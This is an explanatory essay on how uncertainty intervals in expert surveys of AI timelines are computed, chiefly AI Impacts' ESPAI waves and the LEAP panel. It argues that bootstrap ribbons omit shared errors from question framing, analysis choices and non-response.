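# Correlated error and the reliability of uncertainty intervals in expert surveys of AI timelines

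## What the surveys ask and what their intervals describe

In an expert survey of AI timelines, people who work on artificial intelligence predict when machines will reach some level of ability, usually that of human workers or better, and researchers combine the answers into a single forecast. Research groups have run such surveys since at least 2009. Nobody can yet check the long-range answers, so readers have little besides the forecast's stated uncertainty to help them decide how far to trust it.

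The larger surveys often report a 95% confidence interval, which is narrow because hundreds or thousands of people answered. A large sample gives a precise estimate of what the average researcher thinks, but the average researcher may still be wrong. AI researchers read many of the same papers, watch the same benchmarks and answer the same questions in the same wording, so they can easily be wrong in the same direction. Statisticians call such errors correlated, and adding respondents does not remove them.

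### The questions and the people who answer them

The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran waves of it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, inviting people who had recently published at leading academic venues. For the 2023 wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published the year before at five large conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 wave covered only NeurIPS and ICML, and only a random half of the authors there.

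Two questions produce the headline results. One concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents should disregard work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. For HLMI, they should also assume that science continues without major disruption. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts puts each question to only some of the respondents, so the 2023 HLMI forecast uses answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast uses answers from 774.

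Nobody has to draw a whole probability curve. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, in one of two formats that the survey software assigns at random. Half of them say how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get three horizons, 10, 20 and 40 years, and put a probability on each. (For FAOL the last horizon is 50 years. The mismatch began as a mistake in an earlier wave, and the team kept it so that waves would stay comparable.)

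*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports medians from the raw 2023 answers. For HLMI, they were 5, 20 and 50 years in the first format, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the second. Answers on FAOL are much later. In the 2016 wave, the medians for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

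The survey team fits a smooth curve of probability against year to each person's three points, then averages the curves to get the aggregate forecast. Most people quote its 50% year, the year by which the forecast probability of the event having happened reaches 50%.

| Wave | Answers collected | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
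| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two columns of dates are at least 56 years apart in every wave, although the two definitions describe nearly the same state of the world. Many readers see only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found that seven reported at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

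AI Impacts published the 2024 wave in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports its 50% years as 2042 and 2098. It also reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the same number of respondents. It also describes the wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it lists for 2023. The two 50% years come from the press account, so they deserve a little more caution than the rest of the table.

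Portfolio also puts the 2022 wave's HLMI date at 2059, where the 2025 journal paper has 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had already given the earlier date, as 37 years from the survey, and Grace and colleagues also use 37 years. Slightly more than 37 years from the summer of 2022 is close to the start of 2060, so rounding is the most likely explanation, and the difference is not important.

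It matters more whether a forecast is measured as a date or as the number of years until that date. AI Impacts described the forecast as having shortened by about eight years between 2016 and 2022, from 45 years to 37, although the date had moved by only two years. Over the whole series, the date moved 19 years earlier and the time remaining fell from 45 years to 18.

### Three ranges around one forecast

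The 2023 aggregate forecast gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The uncertainty in that forecast could mean uncertainty about the arrival date, disagreement among researchers, or how much the result depends on who happened to reply. Each has its own range, and the ranges differ greatly in width.

The spread of the aggregate forecast over arrival years describes uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive. On the 2023 curve, the probability of HLMI reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The middle 60% of the probability therefore covers 79 years, and another 20% lies beyond 2110. The range is also lopsided, since the curve takes 16 years to climb from 20% to 50% and another 63 to reach 80%. For readers who take these researchers' combined opinion at face value and want to know when HLMI might arrive, this range is much more informative than the 50% year alone.

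A wide aggregate curve can come from respondents who are each unsure, from confident respondents who disagree, or from a mixture, and the averaged curve alone does not show which. Suppose one respondent is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain of 2090. The average of their curves jumps to 50% in 2030, stays flat for sixty years, and jumps to 100% in 2090, so it indicates wide uncertainty even though both respondents are certain.

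The contradictions are visible only in the separate answers. A disagreement band is the range that holds a stated share of those answers. Among respondents who answered in years, the middle 70% put the 50% point for HLMI between 7 and 50 years away, or between 2030 and 2073. Among those who answered in probabilities, the middle 70% gave a chance between 4% and 75% that HLMI would arrive within 20 years. Adamczewski wants such a band in every summary plot. He uses the middle half of the individual curves, because a band holding 95% of them would cover almost the whole plot. In his preferred version, which pools the HLMI and FAOL answers, the middle half of experts gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. He concedes that some of this width comes from differences between the questions and would remain even if every researcher held the same view.

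The shaded ribbon that Grace and colleagues print around their curve is a sampling interval, rather than either of these. It shows the range in which the aggregate forecast would probably fall if other members of the same population had answered. They obtain it by bootstrap, recomputing the average many times on random redraws of their respondents. In the caption, they caution that the ribbon is thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because more people replied, not because predictions converged.

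Simple arithmetic puts a ceiling on how wide this ribbon can be. Each person's probability for a given year lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of those probabilities cannot exceed 0.5. The standard error, which is the typical gap between a sample's average and the population's, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

0.5 / √1714 ≈ 0.012

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to each side. The aggregate reaches 50% in 2047, so the interval there runs from about 47.6% to 52.4% at its widest. Based on the average slopes of the curve before and after 2047, that is a shift of between one and five years in the 50% year. The spread over arrival years, from the same answers to the same question, was 79 years.

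The narrowest range is relevant to the question that the fewest readers have, but it is still useful for some purposes, such as checking whether opinion has changed between surveys. The HLMI date came forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, which could reflect a change in opinion or just a different set of respondents. Grace and colleagues tested the difference among respondents who had answered in years and found it far too large to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). This is good evidence that opinion changed among authors at these venues, but it is no evidence that the later opinion is better.

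"Other members of the same population" means other people who published at those venues. Portfolio reports that the 2024 team expects researchers at the leading AI companies to be underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less there. The sampling interval does not account for the views of people who were not invited.

Adamczewski thinks the sampling interval is of secondary importance and plots the disagreement band instead. This is probably better for general readers, because the sampling interval is easy to misread and the band at least shows how little these experts agree. But the band doesn't measure the aggregate's error either, since widely varying forecasts can still average out close to the truth, and experts who agree closely can all be wrong.

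### A faulty thermometer

Suppose a hundred people read the same thermometer, which shows 22°C when the room is at 20°C. Each person also misreads the scale, some high and some low, typically by about one degree. Their average will be close to 22°C, with a 95% interval from roughly 21.8°C to 22.2°C. With ten thousand people, the interval shrinks to a few hundredths of a degree, but it is still centred near 22°C, two degrees above the room's actual temperature.

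The two-degree fault is shared error, common to all the readers. Misreading the scale is individual error, which varies independently from person to person and so cancels as the group grows. In the formula for the error of the average, the number of readers appears only in the denominator of the individual part.

The bias of a procedure is the gap between its average result over many repetitions and the truth. Its variance measures how much the results scatter from one repetition to the next. If a survey asked a new hundred people every morning, the daily averages would barely differ, so the variance would be tiny, but the bias would stay at two degrees.

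Shared error and overall bias are related but distinct. Researchers might, as a group, predict one milestone too late and another too early. Across many questions such errors could average to zero, leaving no overall bias, even though respondents shared an error on each question. No single correction, such as moving every date forward by five years, would then repair the forecasts.

Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. A 95% interval should have a coverage of about 95%, but the figure depends on what counts as the true value. The morning intervals contain the number on the thermometer on about 95 days in 100, but they almost never contain the temperature of the room. Similarly, the ESPAI interval may reliably capture the average curve that all eligible authors would have given, which is all it is meant to capture. The survey answers cannot show how well it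 covers what actually happens to AI. The outcome for HLMI alone cannot show this either, because whether a single event happens by 2047 does not show whether 50% was a good estimate. Measuring coverage takes many questions with known outcomes. The surveys do include shorter-range questions. The 2023 wave covered 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to fine-tuning a language model.

Disagreement among the readers does not reveal the fault either. Their readings scatter around 22 just as they would have scattered around 20 with a sound thermometer. Grace and colleagues note that very different answers to the same question limit how many of their respondents can be near the truth, but that the average of many noisy predictions can still be fairly accurate. The second point holds only if most of the noise is individual. A wide disagreement band shows that there is a lot of individual noise,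 but gives no information about the size of the shared error.

Only the aggregate forecast's spread over arrival years can include an allowance for an error that all respondents share. A respondent who suspects that the whole field may be misjudging the problem can give an earlier year for a 10% chance of arrival and a later year for a 90% chance, which widens the aggregate. But respondents decide how large this allowance is, and because they rely on the same evidence, they may all trust it too much and make the allowance too small.

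## How a published interval is computed

The aggregate forecast and the interval around it come from one short calculation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes it in full, and Grace and colleagues used the same fitting and averaging methods for the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### From three answers to a curve

The team cleans the data first. In 2023 it started with 17,793 answers, each a set of three years and probabilities, and dropped about 1,350, most of them because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. Falling probabilities are impossible here because anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. The team also converted dates into numbers of years, so "2033" became "10", and replaced "never" with 100,000,000 years.

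Three points do not make a curve, so the team has to assume a shape. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right. Two numbers pick out one member of the family: the shape k, which controls how lopsided the curve is, and the scale θ, which stretches it along the time axis. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

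F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx / (Γ(k) θ^k)

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. For a respondent who attached probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ to the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the software looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

The same fit works for both question formats.

The median HLMI answers in 2023 were 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. For a respondent who gave these answers, a gamma distribution with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 fits closely. It reaches those probabilities after 4.9, 20 and 53 years, and its probabilities at 5, 20 and 50 years are 10.2%, 50.0% and 88.4%. The least-squares fit is slightly better, with a shape of about 1.6, a scale of about 15.5, and probabilities of 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5% at the same three dates. No gamma distribution passes exactly through all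 three points, but the errors here are too small to matter.

The fitted curve also has values for years that nobody asked about. For this respondent, it gives a 59% chance of HLMI by 2047.

### Averaging the curves

To get the aggregate forecast for 2047, the team adds that 59% to everyone else's probability for 2047 and divides by the number of respondents. It does the same for every other year:

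F̄(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The 50% year of this average curve differs from the average of the respondents' own 50% years, which would be useless. Adamczewski reports that the mean raw answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50 years. Only about 875 people answered the HLMI question in that format, so four answers of "never", each coded as 100,000,000 years, are enough to produce such a mean.

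Averaging probabilities avoids the problem because someone who answers "never" throughout contributes roughly zero to every year on the plot, whether the team codes "never" as a thousand years or a hundred million. In 2022, the team coded "never" as the largest number that any other respondent gave. Grace and colleagues found that their results were insensitive to the value.

### Resampling the respondents

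The ribbon comes from a bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error from a single sample. Ideally, one would repeat the survey many times with new researchers and see how much the average curve varied. The bootstrap instead uses the existing respondents as a stand-in for the population.

For the 2023 HLMI question, one redraw consists of 1,714 random picks from the 1,714 people who answered, with each person returned to the pool before the next pick. Some people are picked two or three times, and on average about 37% are not picked at all. The average of the chosen curves is one alternative aggregate forecast. The 2016 team repeated this procedure 10,000 times. For any year, it could then sort the 10,000 averages and take the middle 95%, from roughly the 250th to the 9,750th. Joining these ranges across all years gives the ribbon.

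The 2016 team resampled whole respondents rather than single answers, which statisticians call clustering. One person's three answers are closely related, so treating them as independent would triple the apparent sample size and could narrow the interval by a factor of up to √3, or about 1.7, without adding any information.

The 95% applies to each year separately. The ribbon may contain the population's average for 2047 and miss it for 2035, so the chance that it contains the entire population curve is below 95%.

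Each redraw changes only the choice of respondents. A respondent who is drawn again keeps the same fitted curve, including any error in the fit. The question wording and the list of people invited also stay the same, so the interval does not account for the effect of changing either one.

### How wide the band can be

If numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean of m, their variance is at most m(1 − m), and it reaches that limit only if every number is 0 or 1. The maximum standard deviation is therefore 0.5 where the aggregate is 50%, and lower elsewhere. For 2027, the 2023 HLMI forecast is 10%, so the standard deviation is at most 0.3 and the 95% band extends at most 1.4 percentage points either side.

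The same arithmetic gives the widest possible band at the 50% point for other questions and waves:

| Question | Answers | Widest 95% band (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 259 | ±6.1 |
| HLMI, 2022 | 461 | ±4.6 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 1,714 | ±2.4 |
| FAOL, 2016 | 97 | ±10.0 |
| FAOL, 2022 | 202 | ±6.9 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 774 | ±3.5 |
| One narrow task, 2023 | about 250 | ±6.2 |
| One narrow task, 2016 (smallest group) | 24 | ±20 |

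The 2016 counts for HLMI and FAOL were taken before data cleaning, so their ceilings should be slightly higher. Real bands are narrower than the ceilings because most people do not answer 0% or 100%. Among those who gave a probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%, which suggests a standard deviation nearer 0.3 than 0.5. With 1,714 such answers, the band would extend about 1.4 points on either side.

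Converting percentage points into years requires the slope of the curve. The 2023 HLMI forecast reaches 20% after 8 years, 50% after 24 and 80% after 87. Each of the last two figures is three to four times the one before, so the curve is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time. On that assumption, it rises by about one percentage point a year in 2047. The ceiling of 2.4 points then corresponds to a little over two years either way, and the more realistic 1.4 points to less than a year and a half.

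FAOL's curve is much flatter, so a small vertical error moves its 50% year a long way. Based on the 20%, 50% and 80% years from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, an error at the 3.5-point ceiling would move the 50% year by between 12 and 23 years in either direction. The earlier waves had even fewer respondents. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, but sampling error alone could account for all of that, so I would not read much into it.

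Grace and colleagues plot the ribbon without tabulating its edges, but they do print intervals for the change between 2022 and 2023 among respondents who answered in years. These intervals compare trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. The time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4. For FAOL it fell by 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62. The HLMI interval extends 4.9 years either side, but most of that error probably comes from the smaller 2022 wave. If answers were equally spread in both waves, and half of each wave had this format, the interval for the 2023 wave alone would extend a little over two years either side. That margin applies to a trimmed mean rather than to the 50% year of the average curve, but it is about the size that the slope calculation suggests.

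A bootstrap can give a wide interval. Grace and colleagues quote the results of a 2022 survey in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median among 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38%, with a bootstrapped 95% interval from 0.10% to 0.75%. The median among the AI experts, who were part of a group of only 59 specialists, was 3%, with an interval from 0.49% to 10%, about a twentyfold range.

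The ESPAI papers also include a second kind of range, which is easy to confuse with the ribbon. In the charts of individual milestones, a horizontal bar runs from the year when the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year when it reaches 75%. According to the captions, these bars show the respondents' uncertainty, not the error in estimating their average. More respondents would make the ribbon thinner but leave the bars about the same length.

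### What changes under a different analysis

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to test how much the published results depend on choices made in the analysis. He first examined the gamma fits. A gamma distribution has two parameters and each respondent supplies three points, so some misfit is unavoidable. He judged the typical fit acceptable but more than 15% of the fits extremely poor, with the curve often passing through two of the points and missing the third.

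In one of his examples, the respondent gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Fitting the curve reduces the chance that the event takes longer from one in ten to about one in seven thousand, which changes the odds by a factor of 777.

Adamczewski blames the use of squared error. The miss in this example adds only (0.9998 − 0.9)², or about 0.01, to the sum that the software minimises. Putting 60% where a respondent said 50% would add the same amount, although it would distort that person's view far less. Overshooting a 90% point can never add more than 0.01, because no curve rises past 100%. The software can therefore fit an outer point badly with little added error if doing so improves the fit to the other two. This would explain why, as he noticed, the badly fitted point is always the 10% or the 90% one.

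He recommends the log loss instead. If the respondent's probability is p and the curve's is q, the loss at that point is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

The loss is smallest when q equals p, and for a fixed p it grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. The miss at 150 years now raises the loss above its minimum by more than 25 times as much as putting 60% in place of 50% does. Gamma curves fitted this way still miss some points, but they no longer miss any point completely.

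He also tried dropping the gamma. His "flexible" curves are smooth and use interpolation to pass exactly through all three points. The method behind them is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves so that others can check the analysis. The argument for them is that the original teams gave no reason for choosing the gamma, and without one, a fitted curve should at least agree with what the respondent said.

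Switching to log loss, the flexible curves or other standard families such as the Weibull barely changed the aggregate forecast. Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why, though he suspects it is because most of the original fits were acceptable. Part of the reason may be that averaging dilutes the bad fits. If 15% of the curves overshoot by ten points in the same year, the average for that year rises by only 1.5 points. Bad fits are still a serious problem for anyone studying individual respondents.

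#### Mean or median

Replacing the mean with the median had a larger effect. When asked for the chance of FAOL within 20 years, respondents gave a mean of 12.3% and a median of 2%, because most people thought it very unlikely and a minority who gave high probabilities pulled up the mean. For dates far enough in the future, most people were close to certain and a sceptical minority pulled the mean down. The median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and later crosses it, so it is steeper and gives a more confident forecast from the same answers.

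An analyst can take the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability and get the same curve. This works because each respondent's curve only rises. If half of the respondents give at least a 50% probability by 2060, for example, the same half reach 50% no later than 2060. Means taken in these two ways can give different curves, as with the 457,000-year average.

The median can also move a long way after a small change in who replies, if few answers are near the middle. This is a risk for FAOL in 2080 and 2100, where Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The ceilings in the table above apply only to means, so a median forecast would need its own bootstrap, and its band could be much wider in those years.

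Adamczewski considered a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to about 1.0%. A single answer of exactly 0% or 100% can force the whole result to 0% or 100%, and the survey has many such answers. Capping extreme answers solves this, but then the analyst's choice of cap determines the result. He found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly like capping all answers at 10% and 90%. He thinks that cap is too severe, because one of the survey's formats asks directly for the 10% and 90% points.

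#### One curve for two questions

Adamczewski's most visible change was to combine HLMI and FAOL. He regards them as two wordings of the same question. He also expects readers to remember only one number, and if a paper reports two, they can pick the one they prefer. He therefore pooled the answers to both questions, resampling the FAOL answers so that each question had equal weight.

| Curve | 20% | 50% | 80% |
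|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma fits, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma fits, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, flexible fits, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The FAOL row is his rerun of the original method, and its 50% year is six years earlier than the published 2116. That gap is small compared with the sampling error in the FAOL date, but it shows that two runs of nominally the same procedure can give different results.

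The combined curve reaches 50% 26 years later than the HLMI curve. Almost all of that difference comes from the pooling, since Adamczewski notes that his settings and the original ones give very similar 50% years when each question stands alone. Taking the median cut off the long tail, so the combined curve takes 55 years to go from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 for HLMI and 792 for FAOL. A mean would have made the combined curve more spread out than the HLMI curve, as one would expect from pooling two such different sets of answers. The narrower spread is a drawback for someone who wants the forecast to reflect how much could go wrong.

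He reports high confidence in the flexible curves, which hardly affect the numbers, moderate confidence in combining the two questions, and very low confidence in the median, which affects the numbers a lot. He calls the ordinary mean a reasonable option and says he chose the median only for convenience. The 2073 date is therefore better used as evidence that defensible choices can move the headline date by decades, while the published ribbon allows for about two years. It should not replace 2047 and 2116 as the survey's "true" result.

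Of his changes, he is most confident in showing the disagreement band, rating his confidence "very high". Earlier plots showed only a few dozen randomly chosen individual curves, so readers could not tell how many experts held which view, which the band shows directly. On his combined curve, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2103 anywhere from 25% to 100%. The band holds 50% of the individual curves, whereas the ribbon is a 95% interval, so the difference in their widths would be even greater if the band also covered 95%.

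For short summaries, he recommends giving two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single 50% year, which is good advice whichever curve one prefers. He also replaced the old analysis notebooks with tested open-source code, which AI Impacts planned to use for later waves. The notebooks had worked only if someone ran their cells by hand in an undocumented order. Each of these choices is a setting in the new code, so anyone comparing waves should check that the settings match before treating a shift in the date as a change of opinion.

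### How LEAP pools its forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three monthly surveys of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Many of the survey questions fix a date and ask for a quantity, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. For these, each expert usually gives a median, a 25th percentile that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a 75th percentile that it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

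The LEAP team fits a curve to each expert's three values, as in ESPAI. It uses a beta distribution for quantities with both a minimum and a maximum, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for quantities with a limit on one side only. To measure the error of a fit, ESPAI compares probabilities at given dates, while LEAP compares quantities at given probabilities, so LEAP's errors are in units such as percentage points of work hours. Half of each expert's probability lies outside the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, where the assumed distribution family determines the curve's shape. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in those tails.

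They then average the curves, weighting them to adjust for the make-up of the panel, and call the result a pooled distribution. They also mention bootstrap samples, but use them differently from ESPAI. ESPAI redraws respondents to see how much the average would change, whereas LEAP draws possible outcomes from the pooled distribution to plot it and read off its percentiles. The resulting range describes what the experts think might happen, and it would not shrink towards zero if the panel grew.

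On the question about work hours, the interval depends on how it is computed. The median expert's central forecast for 2030 is 18%. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, while the middle half of the experts' central forecasts, which is a disagreement band, runs from 9% to 30%. Murphy and colleagues also report the typical expert's own range, from the median 25th percentile (9%) to the median 75th percentile (28%).

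To separate doubt from disagreement, they use the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

For work hours in 2030, the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the total variance and disagreement between them for 47%. Across all questions of this type, the shares are 49% and 51% respectively. An analyst can calculate the same split for ESPAI from the individual answers. Respondents who answered in probabilities gave HLMI within 20 years a mean probability of 34.7%, so the total variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.347 × 0.653, or about 0.23. A standard deviation of 0.3 between respondents contributes 0.09, or roughly two fifths of that total.

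The same figures imply that an ESPAI-style ribbon for LEAP would be narrow. The pooled distribution for work hours has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Differences between experts account for 47% of its variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. If all 339 experts answered and counted equally, the 95% sampling interval for their average would extend about 1.6 points either side. That makes it about 3 points wide, while the middle half of the pooled distribution is 27 points wide.

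The pooled range is therefore much more useful to someone who wants to know what might happen, but its width is still not a measured error rate. Murphy and colleagues note that pooling is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts, and they cite a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. If each expert's range is the right width for that expert's errors, adding the disagreement between experts makes the pool too wide. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width may help, but it could still be too much or too little. ESPAI's average curve is the same kind of pool, so it has the same problem.

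## Errors the published interval leaves out

Every bootstrap resample relies on the same questionnaire, invitation list and pool of people who chose to reply, so an error from any of these shifts all the resampled averages together and doesn't widen the interval. AI Impacts assigns some question wordings at random, so readers can measure the effect of those wordings directly from the results. The other errors can only be estimated roughly.

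### Years or probabilities

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents to answer in years (the fixed-probabilities framing) and the other half to answer in probabilities (the fixed-years framing). The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, the second put it 34 years away, and the published figure of 24 years combines the two. If AI Impacts had used only one format, it would have announced a date of about 2040 or about 2057, and with the same number of respondents either date would have had a similarly narrow interval.

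Interpolating between the aggregate curve's published points gives about a 45% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Respondents who answered in probabilities averaged 34.7% for that horizon, so those who answered in years must have averaged about 55%. Chance cannot explain this gap of about 20 percentage points, because with roughly 850 people in each half, random assignment alone would rarely produce a difference of more than three points.

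The published interval does not capture the gap between the two question formats because every resample contains about as many people from one format as from the other. The higher and lower answers therefore balance out to nearly the same average each time. The gap does widen the spread of individual answers a little, and so the interval, but this effect shrinks as the sample grows.

Asking about fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the effect comes from the question format rather than one unusual group of respondents. A plausible cause is that each format gives respondents either the year or the probability and asks for the other. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever be feasible can write a low probability next to all three fixed years. When given fixed probabilities, the same person has to name a year by which HLMI is 90% likely or write "never". People may also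 spread their answers over whatever scale they see. The median probabilities were 10%, 30% and 50%, which looks like a sensible rising series for almost any three horizons. If respondents did spread their answers this way, listing 5, 10 and 20 years instead of 10, 20 and 40 would produce an earlier date.

The answers don't show which format is closer to the truth. Combining the two formats removes the error only if one gives dates that are too early by about as much as the other's are too late. The combined 24 years is almost exactly the geometric mean of 17 and 34, so each format differs from it by a factor of about 1.4. AI Impacts could have used many other formats, so the survey provides a sample of only two for estimating how much format matters, and adding respondents doesn't make that sample larger.

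In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the effect of framing within one definition at 10 to 15 years. The effect for HLMI in 2023 was slightly larger. Framing is less of a problem for comparisons between waves, because each wave uses the same two formats and much of the error should cancel. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

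### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is four times as large. Their 50% years in the 2023 survey were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people. It is also far larger than the sampling error in either date.

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024. It shrank after 2022 because both dates came closer to the present, not because researchers were reconciling the two answers. Counting from the time of each survey, FAOL was 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and about four times as far away in each of the three later waves.

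The definitions support calling this a framing effect. If machines can do every task, as HLMI requires, they can also do every occupation, because an occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one complicated task. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high. But the aggregate forecast for 2047 puts the chance of HLMI at 50% and, on Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the chance of FAOL at slightly less than 20%. Both questions give the same instructions about feasibility and about jobs that favour humans, so those instructions cannot account for the difference.

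The questions that come before FAOL might account for some of the difference between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. FAOL respondents first predict when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, and date that too. Respondents in the HLMI group are not asked to look for the hardest task. Someone who has just dated the hardest job they can think of is unlikely to give an earlier date for all jobs.

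This would be a framing effect, but it would not necessarily make the FAOL answers worse. People who have worked through difficult cases may give more considered answers than people who have only read a one-sentence definition. Or they may focus so much on one occupation that is hard to automate that they overlook how quickly a general system could learn the others.

The questions may also differ in substance. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption, so FAOL forecasts can include the chance that a war or another disaster stops progress. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Suppose the two forecasts were otherwise identical and a disruption would rule out full automation. To lower the 2047 probability from 50% to 20%, respondents would need to expect a 60% chance of such a disruption within 24 years, and I doubt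 that many do.

The connotations of "task" and "occupation" could explain a larger part of the gap. "Task" may bring to mind something short and self-contained, like a benchmark item, while "occupation" suggests responsibility, coordination and years of experience. Grace and colleagues allow that participants may see the two milestones as less closely connected than the definitions imply. In that case, respondents are answering two different questions, neither of which quite matches the survey's wording.

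Some respondents may also think about adoption despite the instruction not to. Sarma and colleagues at RAND did so in their review, which says FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If they can miss the instruction, a researcher hurrying through a 15-minute survey can too. The example is weaker evidence because language models drafted most of the review, though the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

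The survey also offers a third way to estimate a date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line and got a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to HLMI's 24 years than to FAOL's 93. But this result cannot fairly decide between them, because HLMI requires every area to reach human level. The slowest area therefore sets the HLMI date, which should be later than the date for a typical area.

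Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap, and Portfolio reports the same of the 2024 team. I think framing is the stronger explanation, because no careful reading of the definitions puts FAOL decades after HLMI. At least one group must be answering something other than the literal question. If it is the HLMI group, 2047 is earlier than these researchers would say on reflection. If it is the FAOL group, 2116 is too late. AI Impacts could narrow this down by letting a random half of the FAOL group skip the questions about occupations, and by adding the condition about disruption for another random group. Sending the present questions to more people would only measure the same gap more precisely.

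### Who replies

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10% in 2024. Resampling the people who replied cannot show what those who did not would have said.

The resulting error has a simple formula. Let r be the response rate, R the average answer of the people who replied, and N the average that the others would have given. The average for everyone invited is rR + (1 − r)N, so the survey's error is

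R − [rR + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r)(R − N)

The error from non-response equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap between their average answer and the respondents', regardless of the number of respondents. Suppose the non-respondents of 2023, 85% of those invited, would have given HLMI by 2047 a 40% chance on average, instead of the respondents' 50%. The published probability would then be 8.5 points too high (0.85 × 10), more than three times the widest possible sampling margin. The published date for a 50% chance would be about eight or nine years too early.

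The formula also shows that the error depends more on the difference between the two groups than on the response rate. If that difference stays the same, lowering the response rate from 15% to 10% raises the error only from 85% to 90% of the difference.

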